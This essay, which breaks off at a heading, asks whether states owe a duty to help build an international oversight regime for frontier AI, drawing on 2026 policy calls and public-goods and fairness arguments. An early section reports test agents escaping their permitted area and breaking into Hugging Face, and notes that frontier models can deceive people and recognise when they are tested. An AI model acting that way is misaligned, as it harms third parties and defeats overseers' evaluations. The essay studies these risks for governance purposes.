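# Do states have a duty to help build an international AI oversight regime that does not yet exist?

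## The missing regime and the argument that states must help build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, and the United States and China lead in developing them. In 2026, heads of government, scientists and some of the companies' executives warned that frontier AI could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that humans could lose control of it. Such harms would cross borders, yet no single global body sets binding limits on frontier AI, checks whether states and companies comply, and can act when they do not.

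Many governments say they want some kind of international AI oversight regime. Whether they have a duty to help create one is a separate question. It is also a slightly odd one, because familiar duties towards institutions, such as paying taxes or keeping to a treaty, concern institutions that already exist.

### What the regime would do, and which parts exist

Here, "the regime" means the missing international oversight arrangement, which would consist of agreed limits on frontier AI, ways to check that states and companies comply, and a body able to act on breaches.

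An incident from July 2026 illustrates the purpose of each part. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a report in Turkish, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by using software tools over many steps) left the area they were supposed to stay in and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, later traced about 1,200 agents to a message channel that the test did not permit, and found that about 700 had a role in the attack. OpenAI had not switched on all the safeguards that protect its released products. By its own account, it stopped the tests on 19 July after a security alert, worked out the link to Hugging Face the next day, and made it public on 21 July. One company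 therefore chose the safeguards, when to end the test and when to announce the incident. Under the regime, agreed limits would cover tests like this one, outside inspectors would have a right to examine the logs, and a body other than OpenAI would decide what had to change.

Parts of this regime exist at the end of 2026, mostly for gathering evidence and holding discussions. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the panel gives governments everywhere a shared body of evidence and that the dialogue gives every country a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Some governments can also test models themselves. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and bodies of this type have formed an international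 network to compare methods. Companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define thresholds of unacceptable danger, but the promise was voluntary. There is still no body that can act on a breach.

AI models are also hard to inspect. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, has pointed to tests showing that frontier models can deceive people and can tell when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when tested could pass an inspection based on questioning it. Inspectors would need deeper access, which they now have only where a company or a national law grants it.

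### The calls of 2026

In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that nobody may cross (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). On its website, it added that these limits should come with "robust enforcement mechanisms". By early December 2026 no such agreement existed, and the texts that governments had proposed in the meantime were less demanding.

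The most ambitious of them is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September 2026. It contains three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The last demand, the only one that comes near the regime, is that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

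UN members could do everything this sentence describes without building the whole regime. They could explore creating an institution and never create it. If they did create it, its standards might not be binding, and the states it convened once a threshold was crossed might do nothing. The result could be a body that sets standards and checks whether they are met but has no power over anyone who ignores them. That would provide only two of the regime's three parts, in a weak form.

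Press counts of the signatories differ. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release in Finnish, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch. There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. In the latest count, Perspektif found 26 countries, plus von der Leyen, on the Norwegian government's updated list by 25 September. France had joined two days before. The list has extended beyond Europe from the start, with Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and Australia among the first signatories. Von der Leyen's signature does not mean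 that every European Union country joined. Italy and Poland were absent, as were the United Kingdom, the United States and China. Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September.

Nobody on the list took on an obligation by signing. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the text contains no treaty, no commitment and no possibility of sanctions. He called it a promise to want to make rules, not the rules themselves. The same report, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), quoted Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor of AI, who said that a signature from Støre does not govern what an American company develops. Støre conceded that the United States and China would have to take part for international control to succeed.

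A smaller group signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI) and four civil society organisations. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They are more cautious about compliance, promising to keep to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those same authorities. That promise transfers no power from states to an international body, and it leaves signatories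 little to comply with where a national authority has set no standard. This matters for the American companies on the list because the United States did not sign.

Two proposals followed at the end of November, and neither has a text for states to sign so far. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that companies must be held accountable too. The Barbados summit also issued the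 Bridgetown Call to Action, but it is about investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

On 30 November, Britain's Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails: AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The independent checks correspond to the regime's second part, but Burnham did not propose a body to act on what the experts find. Britain was missing from the September list but has moved closer to Norway, one of the list's founders. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement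 of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, covers international governance of AI among other subjects.

The United States and China signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call. Both belong to the UN and the G20, so Guterres's framework and Burnham's compact would at least put the matter before them. Both also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which accepted that understanding and managing the risks of advanced models requires international cooperation. More recently, the American government has taken a different approach. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump brought together a number of top executives, who signed an agreement that is mainly about self-regulation.

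### Public goods, free-riding and non-production

The Paris Call opens with a "shared interest and common responsibility". Interest and responsibility are different things, and a state can have one without the other in the kind of case that the regime presents.

Ten households live along a private lane with no street lamp. A lamp would cost £1,000, and its light would be worth £300 to each household. Once the lamp is up, no household can keep another from using the light, and one person's use of the light leaves no less for the others. A good with these two features is called a public good. Together the ten households would get £3,000 worth of light for £1,000, but none of them would buy the lamp alone.

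Suppose that nine households split the bill, at about £111 each, and the tenth pays nothing, though it could easily afford to contribute. The tenth household is free-riding, which means taking a benefit without sharing the cost of producing it. A household's fair share is what it would pay if every household did what it owed, which here is £100. The neighbours can object that if the tenth household had paid its fair share, each of them would have paid about £11 less.

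Now suppose that every household waits for the others, so nobody pays and the lane stays dark. This outcome is non-production, in which nobody contributes and the good never comes to exist. The tenth household has again paid nothing, but this time it enjoys no light at its neighbours' expense. Since they did not pay either, it is much less clear what they could hold against it.

With respect to the regime, states are on the dark lane. The safety that the regime would produce looks like a public good. If limits and inspections keep a dangerous model from spreading, people in a state that paid nothing towards the inspections are safer too, and their safety takes none away from anybody else. (Not everything that people ask for under the heading of AI governance is like this. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI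 models, according to Xinhua. The owners of a pool of chips can refuse access to it, and a chip that is busy with one user's work is not free for another's.)

The lane example also helps to separate a moral duty from a legal duty and from self-interest, which are easily confused with it. If the households had signed a contract, the tenth would have a legal duty to pay. If the lamp could be put up only with the tenth household's money, paying might simply be in its interest. A moral duty to pay would hold without a contract, and even if the household could have the light for free. Breaking that duty would wrong somebody, who could justly complain.

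The calls of 2026 create no legal duties, so for now they give states little legal reason to help build the regime. Self-interest gives them a stronger reason, but only in some cases. A state does best for itself by holding back if it expects others to build the regime anyway, since it will benefit regardless, or if it expects nobody else to build it, since its money would be wasted. Its interest clearly favours paying only when its own contribution might decide whether the regime gets built. If states are to contribute in other cases, something besides self-interest has to move them, and a moral duty is one candidate.

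### Two arguments for a duty

Nobody seems to have argued in detail for such a duty in the case of AI. The two arguments below draw on work about political obligation (why citizens must support and obey their state), climate change and pandemics.

The argument from fairness has three premises of its own:

1. Most states would gain from the regime.
2. Those who gain from others' cooperation owe a share of what that cooperation costs.
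3. This holds before the good exists, so that it also covers those who would gain from a good that nobody has yet produced.

The argument from justice has two:

4. Justice requires that the regime exist.
5. States must help create the institutions that justice requires.

Both arguments also depend on a further claim, the cooperation premise:

6. Enough other states would do their part for a contribution to matter.

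In either case, the conclusion is that states have a duty to do a share of the work of building the regime. Under the argument from fairness, only states that would benefit from the regime have this duty.

Premise (1) is an empirical claim, and governments already make a version of it. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for a treaty, warns that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe from AI risks unless they cooperate with others. The premise is limited to "most" states because a state whose companies lead the field would bear the heaviest restrictions and might lose more than it gains.

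Premise (2) is the principle of fairness, also called fair play, and it explains why the tenth household acts wrongly when its neighbours have paid for the lamp. Premise (3) is harder to defend, because the standard examples of unfairness involve a working scheme and people who already contribute to it, and the dark lane has neither. Somebody who accepts (2) but rejects (3) can say that states will owe their share once the regime is running, but that until then they owe nothing on grounds of fairness, so none has a duty to go first.

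The argument from justice avoids this problem because, in (5), the institution's absence gives rise to the duty. The premise adapts what the philosopher John Rawls called a natural duty, which covers both just institutions that exist and those that people have yet to set up. The argument depends instead on (4), which requires that people who live without the regime are wronged by its absence, or at least have a claim to it. Showing that the regime would be useful is not enough. One argument for (4) is that a few companies and the governments above them make decisions that could endanger people everywhere, and most of those people have no say. Xinhua reported that Guterres told the Security Council, "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable."

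Premise (4) also puts a condition on what states build. A regime that kept other countries from catching up with today's frontier states could reduce the danger and still be unjust, in which case (5) would give no state a duty to help with it. The September call seems to address this worry, since it asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados put the point more strongly, Xinhua reports, and wanted each country to be able to develop, test and use AI "on its own terms". It is far from obvious that one institution could satisfy Mottley and also limit the number of actors able to build something dangerous.

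The arguments from fairness and justice do not apply to exactly the same states. If a state that hosts leading developers correctly expects to lose more from the limits than it gains in safety, fairness gives it no reason to contribute, because it owes nothing without a net benefit. Justice might still oblige it. If a state held back, the other contributors could complain under the argument from fairness, since they would carry a heavier load than they should, while under the argument from justice everyone left exposed by the missing regime could complain, including people in countries too poor to contribute anything.

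That leaves (6). On the lane, "enough" has a precise meaning. No household will pay more than the £300 that the light is worth to it, so three households cannot cover the £1,000 but four can, at £250 each. A household therefore needs assurance, that is, good reason to believe that at least three others will cooperate if it does. A household that would gladly pay but lacks this assurance may keep its money, and it seems harsh to call that free-riding.

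Counting states is not enough, because they are not interchangeable in the way the households are. Twenty-six governments could pay for an inspectorate and still have no access to the companies it most needs to inspect. Signatures are also weak evidence of what states would do later, since a government gives up very little by signing a text without obligations. The September list therefore lends (6) some support, mainly by showing that states as different as Norway, Kenya and Singapore will endorse the idea of an international institution. The absence of the United States and China is stronger evidence against (6) than any of those signatures is in its favor.

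## Which states would benefit from the regime?

The argument from fairness starts from the claim that most states would gain from the regime. The regime would have at least five functions, and a state could gain a lot from one and nothing from another. It would set limits on dangerous systems, verify that states and companies keep to them, collect incident reports, support shared safety research and coordinate the response to a crisis.

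### What members could keep for themselves

Many goods lack one or both of the features that make the street lamp a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives international examples. A satellite network is a club good, because its owners can refuse access but one more user doesn't reduce what the others get. Fish in the ocean are a common good, because nobody can keep others from catching them and each catch leaves fewer. An oil reserve is a private good, because its owners can keep others out and can also use it up.

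Most of the regime's jobs would produce a mixture.

| Job | What reaches everyone | What members could reserve | Does use deplete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous systems | Lower risk of a catastrophe that crosses borders | Almost nothing | No |
| Verification | Published findings on whether the limits hold | Access to models for testing, unpublished findings | Findings, no; inspectors' time, yes |
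| Incident reporting | Flaws that companies fix for all their users | Confidential reports | No |
| Shared safety research | Safer models wherever companies adopt the methods | Early access to the results | Results, no; chips and researchers, yes |
| Crisis response | Containment of an attack before it spreads | Help from a response team | Containment, no; a team's time, yes |

The limits come closest to a pure public good. Ryan (2026) points out in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a catastrophic loss of control or a biological weapon would threaten people whatever alliances their governments had joined.

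The benefits of verification are more mixed, as one case already shows. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the company gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, to more than 40 other organisations, and to the US government. Britain's AI Security Institute also got access and published its evaluation of the model in simulated cyberattacks. Most governments could read those results but could not run their own tests or use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

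A government without access to the test results gets no benefit from them, so contributors cannot accuse it of free-riding on the testing. They can accuse it of free-riding on the limits and on whatever they publish. They can make access to everything else conditional on a contribution, as a club charges a fee. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the policy think tank IAPS, proposes a structure of this sort for the existing network of government testing bodies, in which core members would make the decisions, associate members would get selected shared resources, and observers would join particular projects. An excluded state may even have a reasonable complaint of its own if members withhold a test result that they could share at no loss to themselves.

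### How contributions add up

The households on the lane needed £1,000 for the lamp, and £999 would have bought no light. Not all public goods have such a threshold. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three rules for how individual contributions determine the amount of a public good. Under summation, the amount is the total of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution. For example, if each household maintains the river bank behind its own garden, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest contribution. If several households put up flood sirens, only the loudest one matters. The lamp follows a variant of summation in which the good appears only once the total reaches a threshold.

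Suppose that three contributors provide 5, 3 and 1 units.

| Rule | Result at 5, 3, 1 | If the smallest contributor adds a unit | If the largest contributor adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold of 10 | Nothing | The whole good | The whole good |
| Weakest link | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best shot | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The rules also create different incentives. A household that neglects its stretch of the river bank floods its own garden along with everyone else's, and no neighbour can make up for it by building higher elsewhere. With sirens, each household has a reason to wait for another to act, because one good siren is enough. Hirshleifer concluded that communities fall short of the ideal amount least under the weakest-link rule, more under summation, and most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation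 of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and their results strongly confirmed the theory.

Limits on dangerous systems follow the weakest-link rule fairly closely, because if one state hosts development that the others have banned, the danger returns for everybody. Blomquist and colleagues therefore recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. But restraint matters most in states where someone could train a frontier model. At present these are mainly the United States and China, along with any country whose data centres a developer could move to. A promise to keep the limits adds almost nothing when it comes from a state with neither chips nor developers, since that state gives up almost nothing by making it.

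Hirshleifer's result is little comfort here because it assumes that every household wants its own stretch of bank to hold. A state that attracts AI companies by regulating lightly may want its rules to be the weakest, at least until there is a disaster. Blomquist and colleagues call the movement of developers to such states "regulatory flight".

Some proposals add a threshold. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* summarises a draft agreement against building AI that far outperforms humans. The agreement would take effect once its signatories represent at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. One reason the paper gives is that members should not bear outsized burdens while they still lack leverage.

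Although everyone knows where a treaty sets its threshold, nobody knows how much participation it would take to avert the danger itself, and that uncertainty may matter more. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments modelled on climate change in which players had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When players were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay, cooperative investment collapsed, even among those who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes.

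Safety research is closer to the best-shot rule, under which the result depends on the best single effort. A method for proving that a system behaves as intended would be useful everywhere, whoever found it, and ten mediocre laboratories might never find it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international safety project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with its own computing power, engineers and access to companies' models. States that could not make the best single effort themselves could still help pay for such a project, since money from Norway and money from Kenya would add up.

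Incident reporting is mostly a matter of summation, since each report adds to what other states know, although reports from the states that host leading developers would usually add more. Crisis response combines several patterns. Chatham House recalls that in 2017 malicious code disrupted hospitals across England and more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, until one young researcher found a way to switch it off and stopped the spread for everyone. But Mengesha argues that the benefits of preparing for a crisis spread across many parties, while the burden falls on those who must slow development, narrow the use of their products or pay for idle capacity, so each of them has a reason to leave it to somebody else.

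The states that would benefit from the regime are not always the ones whose contributions would do the most good. A country may gain a great deal from limits on AI development but have no AI development of its own to restrain. If it owes a share, it would have to contribute in another form, such as money or inspectors.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

The regime might also produce something that states would rather not share. Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety into a technical layer (such as testing tools), a layer of knowledge and a layer of institutions. In each they find something that states can withhold or that is in short supply, so they do not conclude that AI safety is simply a global public good. At the technical layer this leads to what they call the "safety-capability paradox". Research into how a model works internally, for example, may help people both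 supervise it and build a more powerful one. Sharing that research would then strengthen a state's rivals, and if they all moved faster as a result, the world could end up less safe.

The paper sorts safety work by how separable it is from such advances. The relatively separable kinds are monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans, auditing tools, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. The kinds that are harder to separate are alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend), reliability improvements, and methods for supervising systems on tasks that humans struggle to check.

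This mostly helps the regime, because verification and incident reporting rely largely on separable work. Evaluation includes both kinds. A basic test protocol reveals little sensitive information, but evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning are entangled work. Inspectors may need such evaluations for the most capable models, which can recognise ordinary tests.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several regions, holds that all nations have an interest in collaborating on "certain safety research", even with competitors. It names verification mechanisms, risk management standards and risk evaluations as promising areas. The word "certain" matters because the claim that every state gains is plausible for work that reveals little about how to build a stronger model, but much less plausible for safety research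 in general.

Blomquist and colleagues also worry that if safety is a good that everyone enjoys and everyone must provide, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may appear less accountable for it. This worry also applies to the argument from fairness. A poor country that has never trained a frontier model could fairly object to paying for protection against other countries' models, even if the protection is real.

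### Measured against having no regime

Whether a state benefits from the regime also depends on what it is compared with. A state might be better off with the regime than without it, but worse off than under another regime it could have had. Its government might also think the state would be wrong to want either.

The simplest comparison is with a world that has no regime. Leaving other benefits aside, a state gains from the regime if *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *r* is the amount by which the regime lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss the state would suffer in that catastrophe, and *C* is the regime's burden on the state in fees, restrictions and lost opportunities.

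Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost each country ten years of national income and that the regime makes it one percentage point less likely. The protection is then worth 10% of a year's income to each country. A state without frontier companies, for which the regime costs 0.1% of a year's income, gains a great deal. A state that hosts the leading companies and gives up growth worth 20% of a year's income loses, but it would gain if the regime lowered the risk by three points, because the protection would then be worth 30%.

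Poorer states probably gain on this measure. Their *C* is small if the limits apply only to frontier development, and their *L* may be unusually large for their size. Ryan counts many developing countries among the most exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity for an epidemic, their infrastructure has weak cyber defences and their economies depend on a few digital platforms.

Whether the state leading in AI would see a benefit depends almost entirely on its estimate of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. A government that believed this would have good reason to accept burdensome limits if they removed a large part of the danger, while one that put the chance near zero would see mainly the burden.

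The leading state might also try to provide safety alone. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group", which means actors that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. The United States could conceivably pay for a breakthrough in safety research that everybody then uses. But it could not limit AI development worldwide by itself, because American restraint would leave Chinese development unchanged. Even a very powerful state would therefore gain from others' cooperation, although it might gain less than it gives up.

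### Measured against a different regime

States that hope to catch up with the leaders have more reason to care about the regime's terms. According to South Korean science ministry figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. A limit on further development would bind all three but preserve their ranking at the time it took effect. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) expect that some countries with less advanced AI industries will evade international agreements or refuse to join them for this reason.

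Dependence on the leaders is a danger for these countries. In June 2026, Brookings reports, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. If the regime stopped other countries from building such models without securing their access to American ones, they would be exposed to any similar directive in future. How much they would lose depends on the scope of the limits. Brookings thinks the best opportunity for middle powers (countries with considerable resources that cannot match the United States or China) is in industrial AI for places such as hospitals, power grids and railways. Limits on the most capable general-purpose systems could leave most of that work unaffected.

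Many poorer states want access to AI more than limits on it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists what developing countries lack, including technology, public money and investment. It recommends controlled sharing of computing power, algorithms and data, along with development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. A regime that only sets limits and inspects would not by itself provide this sharing or funding.

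China has built an organisation around the demand for access to AI. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its design with those of 14 other international instruments and institutions for governing AI. They scored each one for its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, while the network of AI safety institutes scored −1. They also rated, from 0 to 2, how much attention each gave to closing the gap between rich and poor countries. WAICO got 2, while six of the eight Western and like-minded bodies got 0 and the other two got 1.

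These scores are based on what founding documents emphasise, and WAICO was still a proposal when the researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored it. They found almost none of the machinery an organisation needs to act. But Brookings reports that 29 founding members joined when WAICO started in July 2026, so at least that many governments evidently saw some value in a body built around access.

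They do not necessarily oppose limits. Kazakhstan joined WAICO, signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on secure supply chains for AI, and appears among the first signatories of the call for control that the President of the Republic of Finland published in September. It may want both access and oversight, or just to keep its options open. Washington seems uneasy about such overlap. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, describes Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

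One response is to build access into the regime. Dennis and colleagues call this benefit sharing and distinguish three forms: sharing the resources for developing AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and the money that AI earns. States could make any of these conditional on joining safety agreements. They cite the precedent of "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. If the promise of shared benefits were credible, states could also lose less by falling behind in a race to the frontier, and so have less reason to take risks to catch up.

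The same report gives reasons for caution. Shared technology could spread dangerous capabilities or bring a lagging state close enough to the front that it decides to race after all. Powerful states could use access to coerce others. And a country that plans its economy around promised access may be worse off than before if the provider withdraws it.

Benefit sharing could make joining worthwhile for states that would otherwise lose, but it gives only limited support to the argument from fairness. If only members get the chips, a state that stays outside is not free-riding on them, though it may be unwise to refuse them. Outsiders can be accused of free-riding only on the safety they receive without joining.

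### Measured by the state's own judgement

In January 2026, Anton Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that AI safety advocates should stop asking middle powers to pursue global governance. He wrote that frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that neither will let outsiders constrain it. He pointed to repeated delays in enforcing the European Union's AI Act, and expected the American government to help companies if any of the Act's rules became too burdensome. He thought the UN had no real power over an issue when a major power did not want it to act.

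Leicht also thinks that trying does harm. In the United States, he argues, it ties AI safety to foreign regulation, which makes the cause less popular. In middle powers, it means asking governments to use their limited influence on a global mission, and those governments then stop listening to people who could have helped them with problems at home. He wants those people to work on defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, on the danger that income will move from local workers to American AI companies, and on keeping international relations stable while the technology spreads. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the positive case in economic terms, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI for use in their governments and economies.

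Most of this is about whether the regime is achievable, and it gives little reason to doubt that middle powers would benefit if the regime existed. Leicht's later comments in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* suggest that they would. He says that by default countries without frontier models "capture all the risk" from those models and few of the benefits. Countries in that position would seem to have an especially strong interest in anything that reduced the risk, although Leicht's own remedy is for middle powers to build frontier models together.

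A state that uses up influence in Washington on a failed attempt to build the regime gets none of the regime's benefits in return. Comparing a working regime with no regime leaves out this loss, because it covers only the case where the attempt succeeds.

The case for the draft agreement with the 20% thresholds, which Leicht criticises, also starts from national interest. Its supporters argue that a middle power that does not act must make a "Vassal's Wager" by allying itself with a superpower and hoping that the superpower will avoid a catastrophe and then respect its sovereignty. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* therefore concludes that most middle powers would serve their own interests by preventing superintelligence together. This is a persuasive account of what they stand to lose, but the proposed means are harder to accept. They range from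 trade restrictions to full economic isolation and, in extreme cases, a claimed right of self-defence. Leicht objects that the plan offers members no way out and large rewards for defecting, and a cautious government would understandably agree with him.

Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, starts from much the same facts as Leicht but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that because Washington and Beijing put their rivalry first, middle powers must build safety institutions and keep trying to bring the two rivals in. This explains why others should act, but not how they would succeed without the states that host the developers.

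In a more modest reply, Chatham House compares siding with one superpower to coordinating among middle powers. Siding with a superpower may bring investment and protection, but it does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Middle powers could instead share information about threats, support response teams that work across borders and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. Leicht also wants better defences, and this coordination would let middle powers build them together without American or Chinese consent, though defence is only one of the regime's five jobs.

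National interest can favour other strategies. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan in which middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States and gain leverage from its need for their support against China. A government that found this plan more promising could prefer to pursue it, even if it accepted that the regime would be better than nothing.

In a footnote, Leicht acknowledges that some advocates think reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) is every small country's main national interest. He replies that even if they are right, nobody has got far in persuading governments of this. The September call is some evidence that this has begun to change, though signing it required very little of governments. But other countries' limits protect a country whose leaders dismiss the danger just as much as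 one whose leaders asked for those limits. Whether a country can owe anything for protection its government never wanted depends on what the principle of fairness requires.

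## The principle of fairness, and whether it binds states

A government that never wanted protection from AI owes something for it only if premise (2) holds even for benefits nobody asked for. Philosophers have worked out the principle of fairness mainly for people, and for schemes that are already running, so this section first tests it on the case of the lit lane, where nine households have paid for the lamp.

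### Two versions of the principle

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955. In his view, when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict what each may do, those who have kept the rules have a right to the same from everyone who has benefited from their doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Hart wanted the principle to show why citizens must obey the state.

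Rawls at first followed Hart, but his version of the principle of fairness in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is narrower. Under it, a person must do what an institution's rules require if the institution is just and the person has "voluntarily accepted the benefits of the arrangement" or used the opportunities it offers. Citizens cannot decline most of what a state provides, so Rawls stopped using the principle to explain why they must obey.

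| Condition | On the lane | Does Hart require it? | Does Rawls require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme is just | The households divide the bill fairly | No | Yes |
| The person benefits | The light reaches the tenth house | Yes | Yes |
| The person accepts the benefit | The tenth household wants the light at this price | No | Yes |
| Others bear a cost | Nine households have paid | Yes | Yes |

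The first condition looks odd, because bank robbers can also cheat one another out of a share. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, replies that agreements raise the same puzzle. A hired killer who takes the money and does nothing either owed nothing or owed something that the duty not to murder easily outweighs, and whichever answer is right also applies to the robbers. Tosi also notes that most theorists require only a reasonably just scheme. This matters for AI limits because almost every international agreement treats someone a little worse than it should, so demanding perfect justice would give every government an excuse not to comply. The injustice would be much harder to overlook if a limit permanently shut poorer countries out of the technology.

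The last condition is needed because a beneficiary owes the others nothing in fairness if they bore no burden. Even when they did, the beneficiary does not always owe them something. Tosi discusses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of someone who stops to listen to a street musician and walks on without paying. The listener may be selfish but breaks no obligation, because there is no scheme whose rules the musician and the other listeners have followed and this listener has broken.

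### Why free-riding is unfair even if nobody loses by it

When the tenth household refused to pay, its neighbours could complain that each of them had paid about £11 too much. If 1,000 households share a £1,000 lamp and one refuses, the others each pay only a tenth of a penny extra. Refusing still seems unfair, but such a small extra payment does not obviously explain why.

Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, describes a passenger who rides without a ticket in a town where public transport relies on people's honesty. The service runs just as well with her on board, but she acts wrongly because she gives herself a privilege, free travel, that she can enjoy only because the other passengers do not claim it. If one small country withheld its dues from an AI inspectorate, the other members might hardly notice the gap in the budget, but on Cullity's account that would not excuse the country.

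A government could reply that the passenger chose to board, whereas it has done nothing to obtain the safety that other countries' limits provide. Cullity asks what that choice adds to the unfairness. The unfairness seems to lie in refusing to contribute to something that exists only because others contribute, and people can do that with benefits they never sought. Intending to ride does not explain it, since the passengers who pay intend that too. Free-riding also need not be planned, because a passenger who boards expecting a conductor, finds none, and then decides to keep the money is as unfair as one who never meant to pay. Nor does it require deceit, since a passenger who openly refuses to pay is still free-riding.

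Cullity gives the example of a lake where pollution from fishing boats has begun to affect the catch. All the fishermen but one agree to stop polluting and to help pay for a clean-up. The one who refuses says he never asked for cleaner water and is just carrying on as before. Cullity thinks this fisherman acts unfairly, even if the lake is so large that his own pollution makes no difference.

The argument is good but falls short of a proof. Cullity grants that taking a benefit might matter only in combination with not contributing to it. But he argues that nobody has explained how the combination would work, and that those who insist on acceptance need to explain it.

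### Thrown books and tigers

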